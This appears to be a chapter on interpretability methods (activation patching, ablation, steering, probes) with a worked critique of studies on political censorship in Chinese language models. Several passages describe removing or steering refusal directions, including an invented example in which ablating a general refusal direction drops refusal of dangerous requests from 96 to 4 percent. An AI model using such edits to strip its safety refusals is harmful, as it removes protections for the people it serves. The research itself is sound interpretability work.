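In this invented example, the model's deflections start with "Sorry" and its plain answers with "In":

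| Run | Logit of "Sorry" | Logit of "In" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Tiananmen) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupted (Kent State) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Patched | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The normalized effect is

(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the whole contrast in logits. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

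*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) used this measure on pairs such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass the exam". The model had to fill in "able" or "unable". In Llama 3 8B, patching at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early and middle layers. At the last token, patching the whole residual stream had little effect until around layer 15 of 32. The model apparently encodes the relation at the conjunction and then moves that information to the end of the prompt. The two sentences in each pair had the same number of words, so positions were easy to match. Names of events often differ in length, so an investigator may have to patch at tokens that follow the name.

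Patching a whole activation copies everything in it. To edit only one direction v of length 1, the investigator computes

h + (c − v · h) × v

where c is the desired value along v. If c comes from another run, this is patching along a direction. If c is 0, it is direction ablation, the same projection that amnesic probing uses. Setting c to the average over many prompts gives mean ablation. Steering instead adds a fixed amount, h + α × v, whatever the activation was before. With h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the edits give:

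| Edit | New activation | Value along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Patching, with c = 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Steering, with α = 3 | (6.8, 7.4) | 10 |

Ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary for the model to deflect on Tiananmen. Steering adds the direction to test whether it is sufficient to make the model deflect on Kent State. Patching can test either. Copying Kent State activations into the Tiananmen run tests whether some difference between the two sets of activations is necessary for the deflection, and copying the other way tests whether that difference is sufficient.

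Removing a signal and adding it can give different results. Suppose a model refuses when either of two signals is on, and both are on for Tiananmen. Removing one leaves the refusal in place, though adding one to the Kent State run produces a refusal. If the model refuses only when both are on, removing either one stops the refusal, but adding just one doesn't produce it. Steering at high strengths is also weak evidence, because strong enough steering can produce a refusal on nearly any prompt, even along a direction that the model never uses for refusal.

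### Direct and total effects

An intervention can find components that a lens misses. Suppose an attention head, B, detects that a question is about Tiananmen and writes that information to a part of the residual stream that doesn't directly affect the logit of "Sorry". A later MLP, C, reads it and adds 5 to that logit.

| Component | Added directly to "Sorry" | Change in "Sorry" when ablated |
|---|---|---|
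| B | 0 | −5 |
| C | 5 | −5 |

Direct logit attribution gives B a score of zero, but removing B removes the refusal signal because C depends on B's output. The middle column shows the direct effect, and the last column shows the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later components. Total effects can't be read as shares of the result, because here they add up to 10 although the two components raised the logit by only 5.

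McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that direct logit attribution closely approximates the direct effect. They also found that ablating early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model often had large total effects, though those layers had almost no direct effect.

### Which components carry a gender bias

An early study in this style concerned a difference in treatment much like a topic contrast. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 make it follow "The nurse said that" with "she" more often than "he". They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she":

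| Prompt | "he" (%) | "she" (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1 | 22.4 | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5 | 2.4 | 13.1 |

Changing "nurse" to "man" has a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through a component, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but gave the component the value it has in the "man" run. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value.

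These terms describe the effect of changing the prompt, so they don't match the toy model's terms. Vig and colleagues' indirect effect includes all the effects of the patched value through later components, so it corresponds to the total effect of changing the patched component.

The prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, for a total of 2,873. The average total effect was 112 in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same architecture with random weights, so nearly all of it came from training. Patching about 4 percent of the neurons at the profession's position had as much effect as patching them all. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding or the first layer. Their location is not very informative, because replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word. Likewise, patching the name "Tiananmen" in an early layer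 mostly changes the topic.

To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads together had as much effect as all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads slightly reduced the effect, so the ten are not the only heads involved. The bias was also much smaller in this experiment. After the researchers removed sentences with negative or weak effects, the total effect was 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a model with random weights. On all 160 sentences, the total effect was 0.115.

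An association score such as WEAT can show that the vector for "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones, but not whether the model uses that closeness. The mediation analysis shows how much the model's choice of words changes when particular heads behave as they would on another prompt, though it doesn't show what those heads represent. "Man" also differs from "nurse" in more than gender, since it isn't a profession, just as Tiananmen and Kent State differ in more than sensitivity.

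### Controls for an intervention

The deflection rate on one topic isn't enough to judge an edit. In this invented example, the model answers 32 prompts on each topic, along with dangerous requests and ordinary factual questions:

| Direction removed | Deflects on Tiananmen (%) | Deflects on Kent State (%) | Refuses dangerous requests (%) | Correct on ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
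| None | 75 | 3 | 96 | 70 |
| Suspected direction | 16 | 3 | 95 | 69 |
| Random direction | 75 | 3 | 96 | 70 |
| Unrelated direction | 69 | 3 | 95 | 70 |
| General refusal direction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 69 |

Removing the suspected direction shrinks the contrast from 72 to 13 points and changes little else, as predicted. Removing the general refusal direction eliminates the contrast but also most other refusals, so it doesn't meet the prediction that little else would change. If accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen to 30 percent, the edit might have stopped the deflections by damaging the model.

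Removing a random direction as a control can change an activation much less than removing the suspected direction, so the investigator should scale the random change to the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, the part of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. If the part along the suspected direction is a tenth of the length, the unscaled random change is less than a sixth as large. An unrelated direction, computed in the same way from prompts about food and technology, for example, is a harder test because the model represents that distinction.

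Patching should go in both directions, because a component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. The final test also needs prompts that weren't used to choose the layer, direction or strength. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that didn't hold up on wider text. Earlier research had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples from a general text collection, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases.

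Logits are convenient for scanning many layers, but the investigator also has to read the answers. An edit may make "In" more likely than "Sorry", yet the model may still write "In 1989, the government maintained social stability". People or models should grade the edited answers on the same scale as the originals, without knowing which are which.

### Activations that the model never produces

An edited activation may be unlike any that the model computes on a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. A patch that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because its distance from the center is √2. Enough patches of this kind will produce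 a point outside nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues then measured the shift for three common methods: patching along a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it triggers a computation that the model doesn't perform on real prompts, because the model may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

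Grant and colleagues don't claim that a shift invalidates a result, and they offer a partial remedy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a penalty while learning the directions kept the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that no one knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so a test for harmful shifts can't be checked against known answers.

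A simple precaution is to compare the edited value with values from real prompts. If the real values range from 2 to 8 along v, steering to 10 is suspect. Patching a whole activation inserts a vector that the model computed in another run, but that vector may never occur together with the activations at other positions in normal use.

### Components that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. If the toy model had a backup component, D, that added 4 to the "Sorry" logit whenever C added nothing, ablating C would lower the logit by only 1, even though C had been adding 5.

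McGrath and colleagues found this in a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with that layer's attention output from other prompts. In the examples they show, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct token, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so replacing the output of a layer that had contributed 5 would lower the logit by only about 1.5. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of its variance.

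Researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to do this, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components, which would favor models with backups, but they have not tested this.

Ablation is still informative because the compensation is incomplete. A large effect is good evidence that the component matters on those prompts, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Before concluding that a component plays no part in a deflection, an investigator should check whether later components contribute more after the ablation, then ablate those as well. Patching the component's output into the Kent State run is another check, because it doesn't require disabling anything. These results concern factual recall in one model, so compensation may be stronger or weaker for refusals.

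### Patches that open a dormant pathway

The longest dispute about interventions concerns patching along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues start with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

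Suppose the input is 1 and the investigator patches from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference between the first two units, changing (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the network never uses the second unit on real inputs.

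They found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. In one of their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The aim was to find a direction for the order of the names, and they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If a patch worked fully, the model would prefer "John". The results for layer 8 were:

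| What they copied | Reduction in the logit gap (%) | Answers changed to the other name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, but copying one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit gap. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a signal that the layer doesn't normally send. They consider the residual stream direction genuine because its effect survived the same test and further experiments supported its role.

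Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that any real representation is likely to include some variation that later weights ignore, so a test that removes this variation can rule out good explanations. They apply this test to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the signal. By their calculation, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect remains. They also regard a direction that changes at most 4.2 percent of answers as the result of a failed search, because GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right.

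The 20 percent figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along the line that vector spans, as Makelov and colleagues define the test, gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because in a network with a single output, removing the ignored part of any direction leaves the same line. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

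Makelov and colleagues address the low rate of changed answers by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could change the answer together. For a topic contrast, the result for the whole MLP matters more than either argument. If replacing everything in a layer with its value on the other topic doesn't affect the answer, that layer probably doesn't produce the contrast on its own, even if intervening on a direction inside it can affect the answer.

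In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the MLP activation would have to contribute about −55 percent (−8 − 46.7).

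In a small Qwen model reading movie reviews, a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) just before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole prompt did. Most of this kind of excess has been attributed to how researchers train the direction. DAS usually rewards ever larger effects, so it tends to select parts of the activation that the rest normally counteracts. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of changing the prompt brought the two close together.

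An investigator should report the effect of intervening on the whole activation at the same layer and position alongside the effect of intervening on any direction. A direction with a larger effect than the whole activation is a reason for caution, but it doesn't disprove the reading, since the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also had a larger effect. Directions computed from averages or probes are less prone to this problem because no one trained them to change the output, although they can still carry correlated features.

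### Finding a fact and editing it

A successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the information that the edit changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing first adds noise to the subject of a sentence. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores activations from the run without noise at a few layers and measures how much of the probability comes back.

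"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compares causal tracing results for 652 facts that GPT-J knew with how well each fact could be replaced by editing the weights of one MLP layer. If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, the two should be strongly correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

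Part of the reason is that the average edit success score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also means that a successful edit at layer 6 is hardly any evidence that the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They show that an edit of this type is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

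Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks. Tracing best predicted editing success when the task closely resembled tracing, with a noisy subject and the original answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. So finding an edit that makes a model answer questions about Tiananmen doesn't show where the deflection normally begins.

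### Maps that fit any algorithm

Some researchers test a whole explanation instead of one direction. They write down a simple algorithm, such as "identify the topic, check whether it is sensitive, then refuse or answer", and look for a map between its variables and the model's activations. Then they swap a variable's value between runs and count how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's. A high match rate seems to show that the model implements the algorithm.

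Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment with the same kind of name sentences, their maps reached 100 percent accuracy on language models that had random weights and could not do the task. The maps had in effect learned the task themselves, much as a large probe can learn random labels.

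Requiring the map to be linear avoids this result, but it assumes that the model represents the variables linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. But they found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be informative. A practical control is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If the map scores just as well there, the result isn't evidence of what the model learned.

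### When readouts and interventions agree, and what they cost

Readouts and interventions agree best in the last few layers. Few components remain to transform or compensate for a change there, so direct and total effects are similar. But a lens at those layers mostly shows the answer the model is about to give. In earlier layers, where an explanation would be more useful, McGrath and colleagues found that readout and intervention measures of importance were only weakly related.

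An intervention can support a lens reading, as when swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a Claude model changed the number of legs in its answer. That test worked because the lens reading identified a specific variable, so researchers could predict a specific new answer. With a word like "forbidden", it is less clear how the answer should change, so the test needs more controls.

If a reading differs between topics but editing it has no effect, the model may not use that information, may have a backup for it, or may have already used it at an earlier position. If intervening where the lens shows nothing changes the deflection, the component there probably acts through later ones, as B does in the toy model. In the next section, ablating attention heads in Chinese models shows which of these patterns holds for political topics.

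Readouts take less compute than patching, which is a good reason to start with them. One run per prompt gives lens readings at every layer and position, so 32 pairs of questions take 64 runs. Patching the same pairs at 36 layers and two positions, in both directions, takes another 4,608. If each patched run also generated a 200-token answer, the model would generate about 920,000 tokens. Scanning with logits first and generating answers only for the few locations that stand out takes less compute.

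Attribution patching makes the scan cheaper still by estimating each effect as

(activation from the other run − original activation) · gradient of the score

A single backward pass gives the gradient at every location, so 64 ordinary runs and 64 backward passes cover all 4,608 patches. Bhattacharyya and Wein used this gradient method for that reason, although they consider full patching more precise. Like the Jacobian lens, the method relies on gradients, so it can miss a signal that triggers a refusal only after crossing a threshold. Any location that matters should therefore also get a full patch.

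AI agents can now do much of this work. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and asked it to explain components that earlier studies had identified. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well as explanations produced in a single pass over precomputed results, so letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

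## A worked case: politically sensitive topics in Chinese models

Two 2026 papers by Frank apply most of these methods to how Chinese language models treat politically sensitive questions. The first measures the models' answers, trains probes and removes directions. The second, *How Alignment Routes*, searches for the attention heads involved. Both report enough detail for readers to check the conclusions, several of which are stronger than the numbers support.

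### The same questions, four kinds of answer

Human reviewers read 128 answers from four models to Chinese-language questions on topics such as Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. An answer could fall into more than one category:

| Model | Propaganda (%) | Evasive (%) | Accurate (%) | Wrong facts (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78 | 41 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
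| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9 | 59 | 34 | 19 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0 | 3 | 88 | 0 | 12 |

Half of the answers appear to come from runs in which Frank had removed an irrelevant direction, which changed nothing, so each model's percentages rest on 16 prompts instead of 32. A difference between 94 percent and 0 is still far too large to be due to chance. Two reviewers agreed well on what counted as propaganda (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less on evasion (0.40), so the evasion category is less reliable.

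Refusals are hard to count. For Phi, an automatic count gives three refusals out of 16 in one table and four in another, while the reviewers found none.

The language of the prompt also seems to affect refusals. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, answered all 32 political questions in English but refused some in Chinese. The evidence for Qwen3-8B is weaker. Qwen3-8B refused four of 32 English prompts (12.5 percent) and four of 16 Chinese prompts (25 percent), but the English set covers four tones and the Chinese set includes only the accusatory and provocative prompts, so harsher wording could explain the higher rate.

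*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* provides better evidence on the effect of language. Four Chinese models deflected without refusing, for example by referring the user to official channels, in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

Frank also claims that Phi refuses only harshly worded prompts, while Chinese models refuse even neutral questions about Tiananmen. This contrast would be a good way to tell a rule about tone from a rule about topic. However, in the comparison of languages, Phi refused only in Chinese, and none of the Chinese prompts were neutral, so the comparison can't show whether Phi would refuse neutral prompts in Chinese.

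### Which models show a contrast

Like Kimi-K2 and ERNIE, other models had different results when Frank went from eight prompts to 32. The contrast fell from 75 points to −3 for one version of DeepSeek's v3 and from 61 to 0 for MiniMax. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 ended within 10 points of zero. Only four exceeded 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21.

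Qwen3-8B is therefore a sensible model to study, although its refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. Besides the figures above, it refused 7.5 percent of one set of 120 political questions and 23.6 percent of another set of 72. None of these rates is close to 74 percent, so the screen must have counted other kinds of censorship as well as refusals.

### From refusals to slanted answers

A model can stop refusing without becoming more truthful. Frank gave the 16 Chinese prompts to three generations of Qwen models, with another model scoring the slant of each answer on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier:

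| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16) | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that slanted answers are replacing refusals. Refusals did disappear after Qwen3, but they had been rare in Qwen2.5, and the slant was already close to the maximum in 2024. Also, two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were stock phrases that the scoring model labeled as refusals. A separate 24-prompt test in *How Alignment Routes* shows a clearer shift. Refusals went from 4 percent in Qwen2.5 to 33 percent in Qwen3 and 0 in Qwen3.5, while the average slant rose from 2.62 to 5.0. Anyone who counted only refusals would have rated the two most slanted models as uncensored.

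Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found something similar in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. It gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9 percent). On another 72 (11.1 percent), the answer contained none of the topic's key words, although the reasoning did. Topics involving the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates.

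The comparison group is weak. Qiu and colleagues used only 20 other topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, and the model lost the topic in none of them. By the Wilson formula, zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent, which is higher than the rate for the sensitive topics. Also, only the sensitive prompts asked about a "social issue in China". Answers to sensitive questions kept significantly fewer of the topic's words on average, but without matched topics it is unclear how much of this is due to sensitivity.

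R1's written reasoning works somewhat like a readout, in that it shows that the model had registered the topic but not what kept the topic out of the answer. Qiu and colleagues tried to find out what the reasoning should have led to by giving it to DeepSeek-V3 and comparing V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" were often missing from R1's answers. But V3 is a different model, so some wording would differ anyway, and since it is also from DeepSeek, it may censor the same things.

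Some of the failures came from outside the model, because the API returned an error for four topics instead of passing on an answer. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* cites a study, R1dacted, that traced R1's censorship to the weights and not just the API.

### Perfect probes and held-out topics

To find out what the models represent, Frank trained linear probes to separate 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls. The probes classified every prompt correctly, at every layer tested, in all nine models. In Qwen3-8B, probes did just as well at separating food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. Probes trained on randomly shuffled political labels were also perfect from layer 3 onward. All of these results are for the training prompts, which are too few for a perfect fit to show what the models represent.

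Testing probes on new prompts distinguishes real labels from shuffled ones. When Frank trained probes on five-sixths of the prompts and tested them on the rest, shuffled labels gave about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance. In a harder test, Frank trained the probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, so memorizing topics couldn't help. Accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent across the eight models.

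Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Averaging over the middle and later layers changed most models' accuracy by less than 6 points, but it lowered GLM-4's from 94.8 to 78.8 percent and Phi's from 99.0 to 83.3.

The probes therefore picked up something that the sensitive topics share. Frank describes it as a general concept of political sensitivity, but it could be the subject of China, since the sensitive prompts concerned China and the controls did not. A control group of uncontroversial Chinese topics, such as opera or river systems, would help separate the two explanations. Without one, the probes can't show that a model has learned which subjects its developer wants it to avoid.

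Probe accuracy also does not track a model's behavior. Probes on Qwen2.5 and Phi both reached 99.0 percent accuracy on held-out topics, but 94 percent of Qwen2.5's reviewed answers were propaganda, compared with 9 percent of Phi's.

Frank's main example of this gap is Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that supposedly detects sensitive topics but doesn't censor them. Frank says that Yi never refuses, but also reports a refusal rate of 6.2 percent in Chinese, or one prompt in 16. Qwen2.5 refused at the same rate while writing mostly propaganda. Frank reports neither a slant score nor held-out probe accuracy for Yi, so the example doesn't show that Yi represents sensitivity in general or answers honestly. GLM-4 is a better example because its probe did well on held-out topics at the best layer, and 88 percent of the model's reviewed answers were accurate.

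Based on these results, Frank proposes four levels of evidence for claims about what a model encodes:

1. A probe separates the prompts it was trained on.
2. A probe works on categories it has not seen.
3. Changing the probe's direction changes the model's behavior.
4. The mistakes the model makes after the change reveal what the direction contains.

The first two levels are association in Pearl's sense, and the third is intervention. The fourth is a useful addition because two edits can both stop a model from refusing but produce very different answers. The list lacks the reverse test, in which the researcher adds the direction to a matched question to see whether the model begins to deflect.

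### Removing the political direction

For the intervention, Frank computed a political direction as the difference between average activations on sensitive and control prompts, and tried removing it in four models. According to the paper, this eliminated censorship in all four and produced accurate answers in three. A second direction, the difference between harmful and harmless requests, served as a comparison. Reviewers classified 32 answers from each condition, pooled across models:

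| Direction removed | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Made up or garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose by two, and evasive ones fell by two. The formulas used earlier for rates give a range of −17 to 29 percentage points for the change in accuracy, so this panel doesn't show that the edit made answers more accurate. Removing the safety direction worked about as well, with 25 answers at least partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction. There was also little censorship to remove, since the unedited models already answered accurately almost half the time. Because the table pools the results, readers can't check the claim about three of the four models.

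Frank then compared the political direction with three controls, which were directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction. In Qwen3-8B, the controls changed refusals by at most 2.8 percentage points, or two of 72 prompts. But a political direction computed from eight topics reduced refusals on the same corpus by only 4 to 5 points, or three or four prompts. The drop in refusals from 100 percent to zero came from a direction computed for Tiananmen alone and tested on Tiananmen questions.

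The controls are even less informative for the models that rarely refuse. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused two of 48 prompts before any edit, and one irrelevant direction changed the count by two. In Phi, an irrelevant direction raised refusals from three to seven. Frank describes this as a change in a single prompt, but the count rose by four.

Frank acknowledges another problem with part of the Qwen3-8B result. Four of the eight Tiananmen prompts used to test the edit had also been used to choose its strength. Frank repeated the experiment with separate prompts and concluded that the result held. But the unedited model refused none of the ten new test prompts, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove. At two of the six layers, the edited model refused one prompt that the unedited model had answered.

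*How Alignment Routes* gives stronger evidence that a direction of this kind affects refusals. As Frank subtracted more of the direction from Qwen3-8B's activations, the number of refusals on eight Tiananmen questions fell steadily from eight to zero. When Frank added the direction on matched questions about other countries, the model began refusing 75 percent of the questions matched with those on Xinjiang, but none of the questions matched with those on Hong Kong.

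The direction can therefore both prevent and produce refusals, which is the result one would want. But each topic had only eight questions, and refusals under strong steering are weak evidence, as noted earlier. Other models labeled the answers, and a human audit suggested that they missed many refusals. Correcting for this raised the overall refusal rate from 4.7 to 7.9 percent. Frank also gives no refusal rates for dangerous requests after the political edit, so the test can't distinguish a mechanism specific to politics from a general refusal mechanism.

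### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B stopped refusing after the edit in the first paper, so a count of refusals alone would have shown complete success, but only 1 percent of its 96 edited answers were accurate. Another 39 percent named the wrong event, 20 percent had the wrong date, 14 percent lost the topic and 19 percent were garbled. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and it replaced Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. The paper's text gives 72 percent as the share of answers with a wrong event or date, but its table gives 59 percent. The higher figure apparently includes answers that lost the topic.

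Frank argues that Qwen3-8B mixes its knowledge of these events with the signal that triggers censorship, while the other models keep them apart. That is possible, but the way Frank made the edit suggests two other explanations.

One is the size of the edit. Ordinary ablation subtracts an activation's component along the direction once, but Frank subtracted it between two and 20 times. A component of 5 would become −5 with the weakest edit and −95 with the strongest, which is probably far outside the normal range. The percentages above pool answers from edits of different strengths, including some strong enough to make the text incoherent.

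The direction also carries facts such as the place and the year, because it is a difference between averages. Removing these could make any model confuse the event with another one, whether or not the model censors. A simple check would be to compute a direction for Kent State in the same way and remove it while the model answers questions about Kent State. If the model then describes a different shooting, the errors have nothing to do with censorship.

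Removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B caused no wrong events, so not every edit has this effect. But 35 percent of answers were still refusals, 23 percent were evasions, and none were fully accurate.

### Do politics and safety share a mechanism?

A developer could train a model to avoid politics by extending its existing refusals of dangerous requests, or by teaching it a separate behavior. To tell which, Frank measured the cosine between the political and safety directions, where a value near 1 would suggest a shared mechanism.

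The cosines depended heavily on the choice of prompts. For Yi, eight pairs of safety prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, but 120 pairs gave 0.06. For GLM-4, even the larger set did not give a stable result. At layer 6, the cosine was 0.93 when Frank computed the political direction from a narrow set of topics, but 0.16 (interval −0.16 to 0.30) with a broader set. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for this kind of comparison.

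Even stable cosines would not show whether political censorship and safety refusal share a mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, the political and safety directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of at most 0.06, yet Frank reports that removing the safety direction also weakens political censorship. Two nearly orthogonal directions can feed the same later component, and a cosine measured at one layer can't detect this.

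Frank also compared Qwen3-8B's political direction with GLM-4's and concluded from their cosine of 0.004 that the two models represent the concept independently. But a given vector entry doesn't have the same meaning in separately trained models, so we would expect a cosine near zero even if both had learned the same mechanism.

### A trigger head with small effects

*How Alignment Routes*, the second paper, looks for the components that turn a sensitive topic into a refusal. It first ranks Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads by direct logit attribution, measuring how much more each head adds to the logits of refusal words on sensitive prompts than on matched ones. The top head is in layer 35, near the output. Head 17 in layer 17, which Frank later identifies as the trigger, ranks only 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs.

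Frank then weakened a political direction inside individual heads. Weakening it in a layer 22 head had the largest effect, and the layer 17 head ranked sixth. Finally, Frank patched only the ten heads that ranked highest in this step, so more than 1,100 heads were never patched.

The patching experiment used pairs such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" Frank had the model write the start of an answer to the second question, then measured how much less likely the same words were after the first. Replacing the layer 17 head's activation on the Tiananmen question with its activation on the Berlin Wall question closed 1.13 percent of this gap on average. Copying in the other direction made the Berlin Wall answer less likely after the Berlin Wall question, by 0.34 percent of the gap. Of the ten heads, this one showed the strongest combination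 of the two effects. The effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reversals of their signs produced a combination as large.

It is less clear whether they concern censorship. Any model, including one that censors nothing, is unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen with a sentence about the Berlin Wall, so a head that merely passed on the topic could close part of the gap. The model also refused only nine of the 120 sensitive prompts, so most pairs had no refusal to explain. In Frank's favor, the head attends to the key word on sensitive prompts but to punctuation on matched ones, which would be unexpected in a head that carries topics in general.

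The knockout test is more specific to refusals. After Frank set the head's output to zero, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal words, and one contributed more. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, removing this head reduced the later contributions by an average of 10.5 percent. For ten random heads at similar depths, the average reduction was 3.9 percent and the largest was 7.7 percent.

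Like head B in the previous section's toy model, the layer 17 head has little direct effect on the output but influences later components. The logit lens would not have identified it either, because refusal words first appear in the lens at layer 24, in 7 percent of prompts, and reach 17 percent in the last two layers. Attention heads are also only part of the computation. MLPs supply about 23 percent of the direct contribution to refusal words on the varied prompts and 61 percent on prompts about a single topic.

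Frank did not test whether removing the layer 17 head changes what Qwen3-8B writes about Tiananmen. The closest evidence comes from two American models and concerns harmful requests, not politics. In Phi-4-mini, the corresponding head had larger patching effects (3.4 and 3.3 percent), but the model refused all 30 requests with and without that head. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, removing a larger group of heads lowered refusals only from 30 to 29.

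A further test on Phi, with human reviewers, shows how widely the work is spread:

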